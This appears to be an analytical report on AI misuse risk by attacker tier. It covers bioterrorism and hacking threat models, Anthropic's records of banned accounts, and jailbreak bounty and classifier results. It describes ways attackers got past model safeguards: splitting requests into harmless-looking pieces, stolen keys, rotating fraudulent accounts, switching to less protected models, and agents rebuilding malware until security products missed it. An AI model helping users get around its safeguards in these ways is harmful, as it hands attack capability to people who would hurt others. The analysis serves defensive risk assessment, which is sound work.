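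If an attack did happen, the model implies that a powerful actor was probably responsible, although weak actors are far more numerous. This is because the calculation multiplies by the number of actors only once, but by the chance of success per step N times, once for each step. Suppose 10,000 weak actors have a 10% chance at every step and ten strong actors have a 90% chance. If all of them try a six-step attack, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.1^6 = 0.01 for the weak actors and 10 × 0.9^6 = 5.3 for the strong ones. With three steps, the expected numbers are similar, at 10 for the weak actors and 7.3 for the strong ones. With two steps, the weak actors have far more expected successes, at 100 compared with 8.1. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls.

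A successful attack is most likely to come from actors near the top of the S-curve who are just strong enough to pass most steps, rather than from the most powerful actors. Once the curve levels off, more powerful actors are rarer but hardly more likely to succeed.

AI can help weak actors more by making every step a little easier than by doing one step perfectly. In the six-step example, a model that did one step perfectly would raise the weak actors' expected successes from 0.01 to 0.1, still far below the strong actors' 5.3. It would have to take over three steps before the weak actors overtook the strong ones. But raising the weak actors' chance of success at every step from 10% to 30% would also be enough, because 10,000 × 0.3^6 = 7.3. In hacking, an agent has already completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack, so attackers may soon be able to get much of the chain in a single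 purchase.

Real steps differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step is the main limit on an actor. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides a biological attack into the same kind of chain, with six steps from forming the intention to releasing a pathogen. Its illustrative ratings give a high chance of success for the three steps that involve only intentions, plans and data, a low chance for making and testing the pathogen, and a medium chance for releasing it. Steps that nearly everyone passes don't separate weak actors from strong ones, so only two or three of the six affect the comparison. Having fewer hard steps helps weak actors, but how much depends on how hard those steps are. Two steps with a 10% chance each would leave 100 successes among the 10,000 weak actors, while two with a 1% chance each would leave one.

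The assumption that power helps at every step is doubtful for the first step. A government is better than a lone fanatic at making things, but it isn't more likely to want a pandemic. Sandberg and Nelson also consider only who would be responsible for an attack, not how much damage it would do.

### Montague's critique

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, tries to correct this model but misstates its conclusion. He says Sandberg and Nelson argued that disgruntled students and biohackers are each a small threat but make up most of the danger as a class. In their abstract, they conclude the opposite, that the expected perpetrator "would likely be highly powered". Montague may have been thinking of their warning that shorter chains favour weak actors, but that warning is conditional and isn't their main result.

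Once this is cleared up, the two papers mostly agree. Montague argues that finding out how a newly designed organism spreads in the real world is far harder than any other step. The answer depends mainly on the environment, so nobody can calculate it from the design, and AI can't make up for data that nobody has collected. Every new version needs another round of slow, expensive testing, which only an actor with large resources and an intention to do harm could keep up. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, a single dominant step also favours powerful actors.

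Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, but gives no calculation for those numbers. His argument also applies only to new organisms that spread by themselves. He considers known diseases less dangerous because health services already understand them. That is plausible, but it means his model omits a good deal of harm.

Attackers with large resources are normally states, but Montague thinks states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves mid-sized ideological organisations, and he gives Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshees as examples. These two cults show that such groups can have the motive, but not that they can get past the hard step, since Aum's biological attacks failed and the Rajneeshees used an ordinary food-poisoning bacterium.

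### How much effort will a novice make?

Neither model includes safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) add them in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* by asking how much time people would spend on an attack. Their model covers only novices, defined as people with less than $30,000 available.

One curve, p(t), gives a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm after spending time t on the attempt. A distribution, f(t), describes how long novices are willing to continue. Averaging p(t) over that distribution gives the chance that a typical attempt succeeds, and the risk per year is

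R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success.

The developer calculates R for a world without the model, for an unprotected model, and for the model with safeguards. Experts estimate the curve without the model, and they use tests of the model's abilities to estimate the unprotected one. To add the safeguards, testers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests answered, and the developer adds that time to the attacker's. If an attack would take two months with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards takes three more, the chance of success that a novice used to have after two months now comes after five. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk without any model. (The printed formula for the world without a model contains the curve for an unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

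The table shows how this works with invented numbers, for safeguards that take five months to evade.

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance of success, no model | Chance, unprotected model | Chance, with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 18% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 2% | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.06% | 0.64% | 0.18% |

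The unprotected model raises the average chance by 0.58 percentage points and the safeguarded one by 0.12, so the safeguards remove about four fifths of the uplift. The rest comes entirely from the 2% of novices who would spend two years. To work out the remaining risk, a developer therefore needs to know how many very persistent people there are, which is probably the hardest part of the distribution to estimate.

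Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make them conservative. For example, they assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. The second assumption looks optimistic, because people might attempt attacks that used to seem hopeless if an AI model makes them look possible.

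Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that defeats the safeguards completely. In their example, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices need time to carry out an attack. A developer who responds within a month would be fast enough. This doesn't apply to attacks that take only days, which they leave as an open problem.

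### Putting all the tiers on one curve

The model can't rank the tiers because its $30,000 limit excludes most criminal groups and all states. The same idea works for those groups and states if money replaces time. Dividing an attacker's budget by the price of an attempt gives the number of attempts they can afford, and the example curve from the section on repeated attempts gives the chance of getting an answer in that many attempts.

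At $1 per attempt, an individual with $100 gets the answer 70% of the time and a group with $10,000 gets it 97% of the time. At $100 per attempt, the individual's chance falls to 5% and the group's to 70%. A state programme with $100 million succeeds 99.97% of the time at the lower price and 99.7% at the higher one. Raising the price a hundredfold therefore stops the individual almost every time, hinders the group and makes no practical difference to the state.

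To get from there to risk, one has to multiply by everything else:

expected deaths per year = number of actors × share who try × chance of getting the answer × uplift from the answer × deaths per success

The inputs below are invented and chosen so that each tier would cause 100 expected deaths a year if everyone who tried got the answer.

| | Individuals | Groups | State programmes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
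| Number of actors | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share who try in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Uplift from the answer | 0.1 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The next table adds the cost curve and then changes one input at a time.

| Assumptions | Price per attempt | Individuals | Groups | State programmes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
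| As above | $1 | 70 | 97 | 100 |
| As above | $100 | 5 | 70 | 100 |
| Individuals ten times as likely to try | $100 | 48 | 70 | 100 |
| States gain a tenth as much from the answer | $100 | 5 | 70 | 10 |
| Individuals' attacks a hundred times as deadly | $100 | 476 | 70 | 100 |

The higher price cuts total expected deaths by about a third, and most of the reduction comes from individuals, though a published jailbreak would largely undo it. The cost curve has only a limited effect on the ranking. A state is 1.4 times as likely as an individual to get the answer at $1 per attempt and about 21 times as likely at $100, but the other inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

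Deaths per success is probably the most uncertain input for individuals. A lone attacker with conventional weapons may kill a few people or a few dozen. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates 2.5 million deaths from an epidemic started by one person, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The ranking therefore depends on whether a model could let one person do damage on a scale that used to require an organisation. If it could, individuals rank first even when attempts are expensive. Otherwise, they rank last in this example whenever attempts are expensive, unless states gain very little.

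Historical data also suggest that the largest attacks carry most of the risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an estimate that a chemical or biological terrorist attack ten times deadlier than another is about a third as likely. If that pattern holds, the deadlier attacks account for about three times as many expected deaths. Extending it to attacks much larger than past ones is crude, but it's a reason not to rank tiers by how often they attack.

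### Why experts may gain less

States have a low uplift in the example because their specialists already know most of what they could learn from a model. Uplift is also limited by how often a team would succeed without AI. If that is 95% of the time, even a perfect model can add only five percentage points.

Righetti's estimates, published by the research organisation GovAI, show how this works among individuals. He compares a baseline with a hypothetical future AI system that coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. The first four columns are his inputs, and the last is their product, which leaves out his estimates of who would be caught.

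| Training | Number of people | Able to make a virus, baseline → with AI | Would try in a year, per million, baseline → with AI | Able people who try, per century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhD in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.9 → 1.8 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.6 → 13 |
| Everyone else considered | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.2 → 4 |

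Individually, biologists with PhDs gain the most from AI in percentage points, at 20 compared with 10 and 0.9 for the other two groups, although their relative gain is the smallest, a doubling compared with about tenfold. The less-trained groups dominate because they are so large and because Righetti expects them to try more often once the attack looks feasible. People with PhDs account for about half of the able people who try in the baseline, but only about a tenth with the AI coach. Sandberg and Nelson predicted this reversal for a shorter chain.

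Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further safeguards, though the ranges around these figures overlap (0.02 to 1.4% and 0.15 to 13%). Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

These numbers are for a hypothetical model that meets a capability threshold. To meet it, the model must enable an additional 10% of people with science degrees in a trial to make a virus about as complex as influenza. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier found no such gain with models from mid-2025. Righetti also assumes that about one attack in five would cause an epidemic. Montague would presumably put that chance much lower for any new organism whose spread nobody had tested. The whole estimate is proportional to this chance, so the disagreement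 could matter as much as anything about AI.

The limit on how much specialists can gain applies only to tasks they can already do. When a model solves a problem they couldn't solve, their chance of success without it was close to zero, so the uplift can be large. This has already happened in cryptography with the HAWK attack, and a government codebreaking agency could make better use of such a result than a novice could. The same could happen in biology if AI could identify dangerous viruses that scientists don't yet know about. Adding that ability raises Righetti's estimate, which covers only lone attackers, from 14,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year. A state programme would face fewer practical obstacles to using the same discovery.

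The tier that gains most may change as models improve. Expert-level answers mainly help people who aren't experts, but answers that go beyond what experts know also help attackers with the staff and laboratories to act on them.

### The dispute over lone actors

The philosopher Toby Ord explains why individuals are a concern in an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, a blog series that disputes leading estimates of existential risk, including risks from biology. Very few people want to cause a worldwide catastrophe, he argues, but as technology spreads, the number of people who could try grows thousands or millions of times larger, and that group becomes more likely to include someone who wants to. On this view, biological attacks have been rare because the people who wanted to carry them out couldn't.

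In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that AI safety work concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. Hersman formerly directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson co-authored the 2020 model. They also argue that tests for pandemic risk are little help in assessing chemical weapons or explosives, which involve different technical steps and could still kill many people. Companies don't have the classified intelligence needed to judge which groups are dangerous, and governments don't have the companies' data on suspicious users.

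Hersman and Nelson's complaint is about attention, and they don't estimate how much of the risk comes from states. Their complaint is compatible with Righetti's figures, which cover only individuals and very small groups. Righetti says misuse by states needs a separate analysis. His estimates can show that AI shifts risk from highly trained individuals to less trained ones, but not that individuals are more dangerous than governments.

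In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni rejects both worries. He accepts that an unrestricted model could help with some of the technical work, but thinks a loner would still struggle to obtain the right material and deliver it effectively. He argues that someone that angry would more likely buy a gun. He sees no reason for Russia, China, North Korea or Iran to use AI to develop a new biological weapon when older ones would work, and he challenges his readers to name a terrorist group with such ambitions.

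Mauroni is right that actors capable of an attack aren't necessarily likely to attempt one. According to *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, the United States assesses that North Korea and Russia have active biological weapons programmes, but having a programme is very different from using the weapons. His argument is weaker for groups, because Aum Shinrikyo did want to use such weapons. It also assumes that an AI model only collects published research, so it doesn't address a model that can go beyond that research.

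The 2026 US intelligence threat assessment calls lone attackers the most likely terrorist threat to the American homeland, as WFMD (2026) reported, and finds that ISIS and al-Qaeda have become much less able to carry out complex attacks. But the assessment covers all kinds of terrorism and ranks threats by likelihood. The worked example already assumes that individuals make 1,000 attempts a year and a state makes one, and individuals still carry the least risk under the original inputs.

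I would put most weight on this difference between likelihood and severity when reading the dispute.

A developer also has to consider which risks its safeguards can reduce. In the example, raising the price of an attempt from $1 to $100 removes most of the danger from individuals, so focusing on them can be reasonable even for someone who thinks they carry the smaller share of the risk. Groups are harder to stop. They still get the answer 70% of the time at $100 per attempt, and the price would have to reach $10,000 to cut their success rate to the individual's 5%.

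## What do recorded misuse cases show?

The previous section ranked the tiers using invented inputs. AI companies' records of banned accounts provide some real data on who misuses models and what they ask for. Anthropic published two detailed sets of these records in 2026.

### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify each user's actions under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, calculated by adding three parts.

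| Part | Points | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 0 to 35 | clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | how far the model could help with the requested harm, and whether the user had access to tools that can act automatically |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

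Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add the three instead, to catch partial warning signs such as an inexperienced user who produces working attack code by accident. With 30 points for vulnerability, 20 for impact and none for threat, that user would score 50 instead of zero. The drawback is that the score measures how much attention an account deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

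The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread, the average rose by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial but less dramatic than the percentages suggest. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Requests for help developing attack tools fell by 12%, while requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Attackers who ask for help finding accounts have usually already broken into the network.

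Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of different techniques an actor used had a similarly weak correlation, at 0.27. Guru and colleagues conclude that defenders can no longer judge how dangerous someone is by how skilled they seem.

I think this is somewhat overstated. The study has no figure for earlier years, so it can't show that skill used to be a better guide. The sample also leaves out unskilled people who did nothing alarming, which tends to weaken any link between skill and risk. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and it can be hard to tell what the person knew from what the model contributed.

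The account with the maximum score of 100 also fits the old picture fairly well. It belonged to a suspected state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, but it built software that let Claude carry out most stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. Building that software probably took skill at the time, but by 2026 anyone could download public tools that did much of the same work.

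### A hacktivist and an espionage group

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual operations from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, so they aren't typical.

In one case, a single French-speaking hacktivist, a politically motivated hacker, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets and stole, among other things, about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Claude helped develop an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and worked on at least four sites. It also helped build a search engine that used tens of millions of rows of stolen data to let visitors look up people linked to a political movement by name.

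On RAND's scale, this is roughly an OC2 operation, with one capable person and several weeks of work. In 2024, RAND's experts thought operations in that tier were fairly unlikely to find and exploit an unknown flaw, but they had in mind attacks on a technology company, which is probably a harder target than a party's website. The hacktivist had motivation, time and probably some skill. Dollar estimates of an attack's cost assume that the attacker pays for the queries, but this campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense.

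The state-linked operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, matches public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

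This group already had intelligence targets and malware for Windows, Android and iPhones. Claude added labour and speed by helping to set up phishing sites, running commands on victims' systems and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Defenders normally slow down an attacker by learning to recognise its tools, which is much less effective when the tools are rebuilt automatically.

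### The biology cases involved scientists

Anthropic also describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All five involved working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

| Subject | What the researchers had | What Claude supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chikungunya virus | planned work at a military research institute | nothing for the grant application, which a classifier blocked; later, editing of research documents |
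| Avian influenza | an institution and probably virus samples | help with study design, data analysis and writing, from two weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | access to high-containment laboratories | a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins | a state-supported programme with a stated medical aim | a database of toxins and software to optimise them |
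| Other toxins and a viral protein | projects in a national research programme | computational redesign and help with progress reports |

By Lewis and colleagues' argument, these people are the most able to use an answer, because they already have the training, equipment and materials. It is less clear how much they gained. Anthropic estimates that the influenza researcher got mostly clerical help from thousands of messages. Getting a grant application written in an hour saves an expert a good deal of time, but someone still has to do the experiments.

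Claude's biology classifier barely hindered the two toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons and these researchers were working on new compounds. A safeguard built for one tier of attacker can therefore work as intended and still do little to stop another.

Novices may not be rare, even though none appear in these five cases. Anthropic picked cases that were hard to judge, and it expects its safeguards to stop most people who state a harmful purpose openly, but it doesn't say how many such people there were. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

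### Have state hackers lost their advantage?

According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, AI has removed the skill advantage that once set state hackers apart from lone criminals. Anthropic writes in one passage that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. In another, it goes further, saying that the main difference between state-sponsored and smaller criminal groups is now their intent.

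The cases support the claim about labour. One person ran a campaign against 42 targets, which would have been a lot of work for a small team. In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group extracted more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from the systems of over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The report has little evidence that criminals can now break into the same targets as states, which the broader claim requires. The hacktivist attacked parties, media outlets and their suppliers, while the Russian group went after ministries, embassies and defence companies. Anthropic also notes that humans directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. The report doesn't compare these attackers with equally skilled ones who worked without AI, so the cases can't show how much of the success was due to the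 model.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that states still have an advantage. The UK's NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week in 2026 and traced most of them to hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). This is indirect evidence about skill, since states may be more interested in nationally significant targets. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to remain concentrated among highly capable states, which can afford to adapt models or build their own systems.

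In November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about software that security testers originally developed to probe their clients' systems. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC finds that this software lets attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect.

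This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, and it supports Anthropic's narrower claim. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the tool that currently concerns the NCSC most, so the two tiers share some tools. But sharing tools narrows the gap between them most against badly defended targets, which states never needed their best people to attack.

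The November finding is recent. Only three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding. Attackers may have caught up since, or they may have switched to AI tools without breaking into many more systems.

### Whom the records miss

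A company can only describe the attackers it catches. Suppose 900 unskilled and 100 skilled attackers use a model, and the company catches half of the unskilled ones and 5% of the skilled ones. Its records then contain 450 unskilled attackers and five skilled ones, so skilled attackers make up only about 1% of the records even though they are 10% of all attackers.

The bias could be even larger for state programmes, which have the most practice at hiding. Several of the actors Anthropic caught had used methods that would have hidden a more careful actor. The hacktivist used stolen keys, so the queries were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. The chikungunya researchers used a platform that accessed Claude through a service that didn't record the content. Anthropic banned the accounts behind that platform, but its operator returned within days.

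Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't appear in any AI company's records. The NCSC attributes the rise in attacks partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Its evidence comes from incidents that organisations reported, so it can include attackers who run their own models, but not break-ins that nobody noticed.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, during the period. This may be because the safeguards were strong or because most people had no access to Mythos. But a few skilled users could also have escaped detection.

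### How many queries can a rich attacker get?

The best evidence on this comes from distillation, training one model on the answers of another. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids companies to use it to copy Claude without permission. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by operators it links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 860 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved to another.

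At that rate, the number of attempts needed to get past a safeguard hardly limits an attacker. If a request gets an answer once in a million independent attempts, an attacker would have a 63% chance of success after about eight hours.

This is an upper bound, because most distillation queries look like ordinary programming work, and a million questions about pathogens would attract far more attention. If each of the 3,500 accounts lasted for only ten harmful requests, the attacker would get 35,000 attempts, and the chance of success on the same request would be about 3.4%. The number of accounts would then limit the attacker more than money would. Alibaba also has enormous resources, so its campaign is a poor guide to what a novice could obtain, although resellers now offer smaller buyers some of the same access.

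### Did repeated attempts decide any case?

The closest match to a sampling-based attack is also a distillation case. An AI company that Anthropic doesn't name sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get it to reveal its hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the techniques that had worked to run a larger campaign. A well-funded attacker would probably proceed the same way, searching for a few techniques that work and then reusing them with little effort. However, this company wanted training data, not help with a weapon or a break-in.

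In the hacking cases, repetition mattered most after the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards. The Russian group's agents kept rebuilding malware until security products failed to detect it. A group in Hunan, China, which included two undergraduates, had agents revise attack code and test it on copies of the target product until it worked. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Both groups could check each attempt automatically.

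Attackers who met a refusal usually tried something simpler than sending thousands of variations. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, who got further by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. A user linked to a Chinese police unit asked again after a refusal and got a document that named ten citizens to target for "control". This was repeated asking on a small scale, though Anthropic doesn't say how many tries it took.

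Others switched to a less protected model. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that wanted to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Zhipu could presumably have afforded many more attempts on Fable, but it had an easier option.

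None of Anthropic's published cases shows repeated sampling as the decisive step in getting dangerous help from a model. This is limited evidence against its importance, because Anthropic's report rarely gives the number of failed attempts before a success. Attackers also have little reason to pay for thousands of attempts while rewording a request or switching models is enough, but that could change if developers block these easier routes.

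## Which safeguards work against which tier?

Refusal training and classifiers lower the chance that an attempt works. Bans and identity checks make failed attempts harder to recover from, while monitoring and patching shorten the time an attacker can keep using a successful method. Money helps attackers overcome some of these safeguards much more than others.

### Lowering the chance per attempt

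In Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model protected by classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions.

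That system withstood determined people, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which was too much for a product. The low refusal and computing figures often quoted from the same 2025 paper belong to a later version, which refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed. That version was practical for customers, but it covered only chemical weapons and was tested only against automated attacks.

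Sharma and colleagues also tried a sample of the participants' attempts on different combinations of safeguards. Refusal training alone let 14% succeed, hardly fewer than the 16% that succeeded against a model without it. A classifier on the inputs cut this to 2%, and a second one on the outputs cut it to 0.5%. (Even the unprotected model scored only 16%, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer what they wanted.)

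*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robust successor that needs little computing power. It judges each answer together with the question, which makes disguised requests easier to recognise. It saves computing by first running a simple probe on the numbers the model calculates as it writes, then sending only the 5.5% of traffic flagged as suspicious to a larger classifier. The table compares it with the older design and two intermediate versions. A "serious hole" here is a jailbreak that answers at least six of eight test questions with half the detail of an unprotected model.

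| System | Attempts by testers | Serious holes found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

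The last column is relative to the older classifiers, not to the model. If the older ones added about 25% to the cost of running the model, as they did in 2025, the new ones add less than 1%. This is the clearest gain in the table, because a safeguard that adds so little cost can run on all traffic.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak, which here means one that gets answers to all eight questions. But at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up only 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

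Classifiers can protect even when attackers get past them, which a count of holes leaves out. Attackers often have to disguise both the question and the answer, and this makes the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such disguise and to 32% under another. A novice would struggle to tell which answers are wrong. But the two disguises lowered accuracy by very different amounts, so a patient attacker can look for one that reduces it less.

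The testers found one serious hole in 1,736 hours, roughly one person's working year. If that reflects the true rate, someone working alone for a week would have a 2% chance of finding one, and a professional working for five weeks would have an 11% chance. RAND's crime syndicate, with ten people working for four months, would have a 97% chance. A state operation with 100 people working for a year could expect to find about 100. A rate based on a single discovery could easily be several times too low or far too high, and a real novice would do worse than a bounty hunter. But one person's week and a hundred people's year differ so much that most errors in the rate would not change the ranking.

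Results for Fable 5 are similar. Its public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media, and produced two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks but no universal one. Outside partners found a handful more. Anthropic reported at launch that the UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. These results fit the pattern of classifiers stopping most individuals and slowing down specialist teams.

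### A shift or a change of slope?

Whether classifiers can stop a rich attacker depends on how they change the cost curve. If a classifier cuts the chance of success on every request by the same factor, the number of attempts needed rises by that factor and the whole curve moves to the right. Its slope stays the same, because the classifier hasn't changed how rare very hard requests are compared with easy ones.

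A classifier could also protect some requests much more than others. For example, a hypothetical classifier might square each request's chance of success per attempt, reducing 10% to 1% and 0.1% to one in a million. If the average failure rate fell as N^(−b) without this classifier, it falls as N^(−b/2) with it. The table applies both kinds of classifier to the Beta example from the section on repeated attempts. I chose the uniform factor (0.13) so that both give the same success rate on the first attempt.

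| Attempts per request | No classifier | Every chance cut by the same factor | Every chance squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 34% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 91% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 90% |

The first classifier hardly matters to somebody who can afford a million attempts. The second still blocks one request in ten.

Neither of Anthropic's trials shows whether real classifiers shift the curve of success against attempts or change its slope. Anthropic reported how many holes testers found but did not measure how success on each request grew with the number of attempts. In the 2025 programme, the hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so difficulty varied. Without the same figures for an unprotected model, nobody can tell whether the classifiers widened that spread. Halder and colleagues' theory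 predicts a different shape of curve when safety training is strong relative to the attack, but their experiment compared two different models, not one model with and without a defence. Developers should assume that classifiers shift the curve until someone measures a change in its slope.

### Making failure expensive

Bans work on the attacker's budget. Suppose an attacker makes N attempts at c dollars each. The developer flags each attempt with probability q and bans an account after k flags, and a new account costs a dollars. The attacker can then expect Nq flags and Nq/k bans, so the total cost is

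Nc + (Nq/k)a

At one cent each, 10,000 attempts cost $100. If the developer flags one attempt in five and bans an account after five flags, the attacker loses 400 accounts. Replacing them at an illustrative $20 each adds $8,000, raising the average cost per attempt from one cent to 81 cents.

Account bans can be decisive against an individual. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding per attempt, $1,000 buys 100,000 attempts and near-certain success when there are no bans. Bans reduce that to about 1,200 attempts and a 12% chance. They barely lower the odds for a criminal group with $100,000, which still gets more than 120,000 attempts at the full price of $20 per account.

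Buying accounts in bulk weakens bans further. If accounts cost $1 each, replacing 400 adds only $400, and an attempt costs five cents. The individual's $1,000 then buys 20,000 attempts and an 86% chance of success. Bans therefore protect against individuals only while individuals can't buy from the sellers that large operators use, and resellers already give smaller buyers some access to those sellers. Stolen keys weaken bans even more, because the thief pays nothing for the account and the ban falls on its owner.

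The developer can't simply lower k to compensate. If a classifier mistakenly flags 0.05% of requests from a legitimate customer who sends 1,000 a day, that customer would collect five flags in ten days and lose their account. Developers have to count flags relative to traffic or let them expire, and either rule favours an attacker who is patient or has plenty of harmless traffic to hide in.

Identity checks help because they limit how many accounts an attacker can open, however much money the attacker has. In the example, one account lasts 25 attempts on average, so somebody who can pass the check only once has a 0.25% chance of getting the answer. Ten accomplices with one account each have a 2.5% chance together. An operator with 3,500 accounts, as in the distillation campaign against Claude, would get 87,500 attempts and almost certainly succeed, so the check has to be hard to pass in bulk.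 Even then, it may do little against a state programme, since governments can issue genuine passports in invented names.

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring an attacker's effort in time instead of dollars. Their hypothetical developer suspends a suspicious account, then warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the police. Banning testers would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them continue and adds a penalty to their recorded time for each ban they would have received. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts then adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't try.

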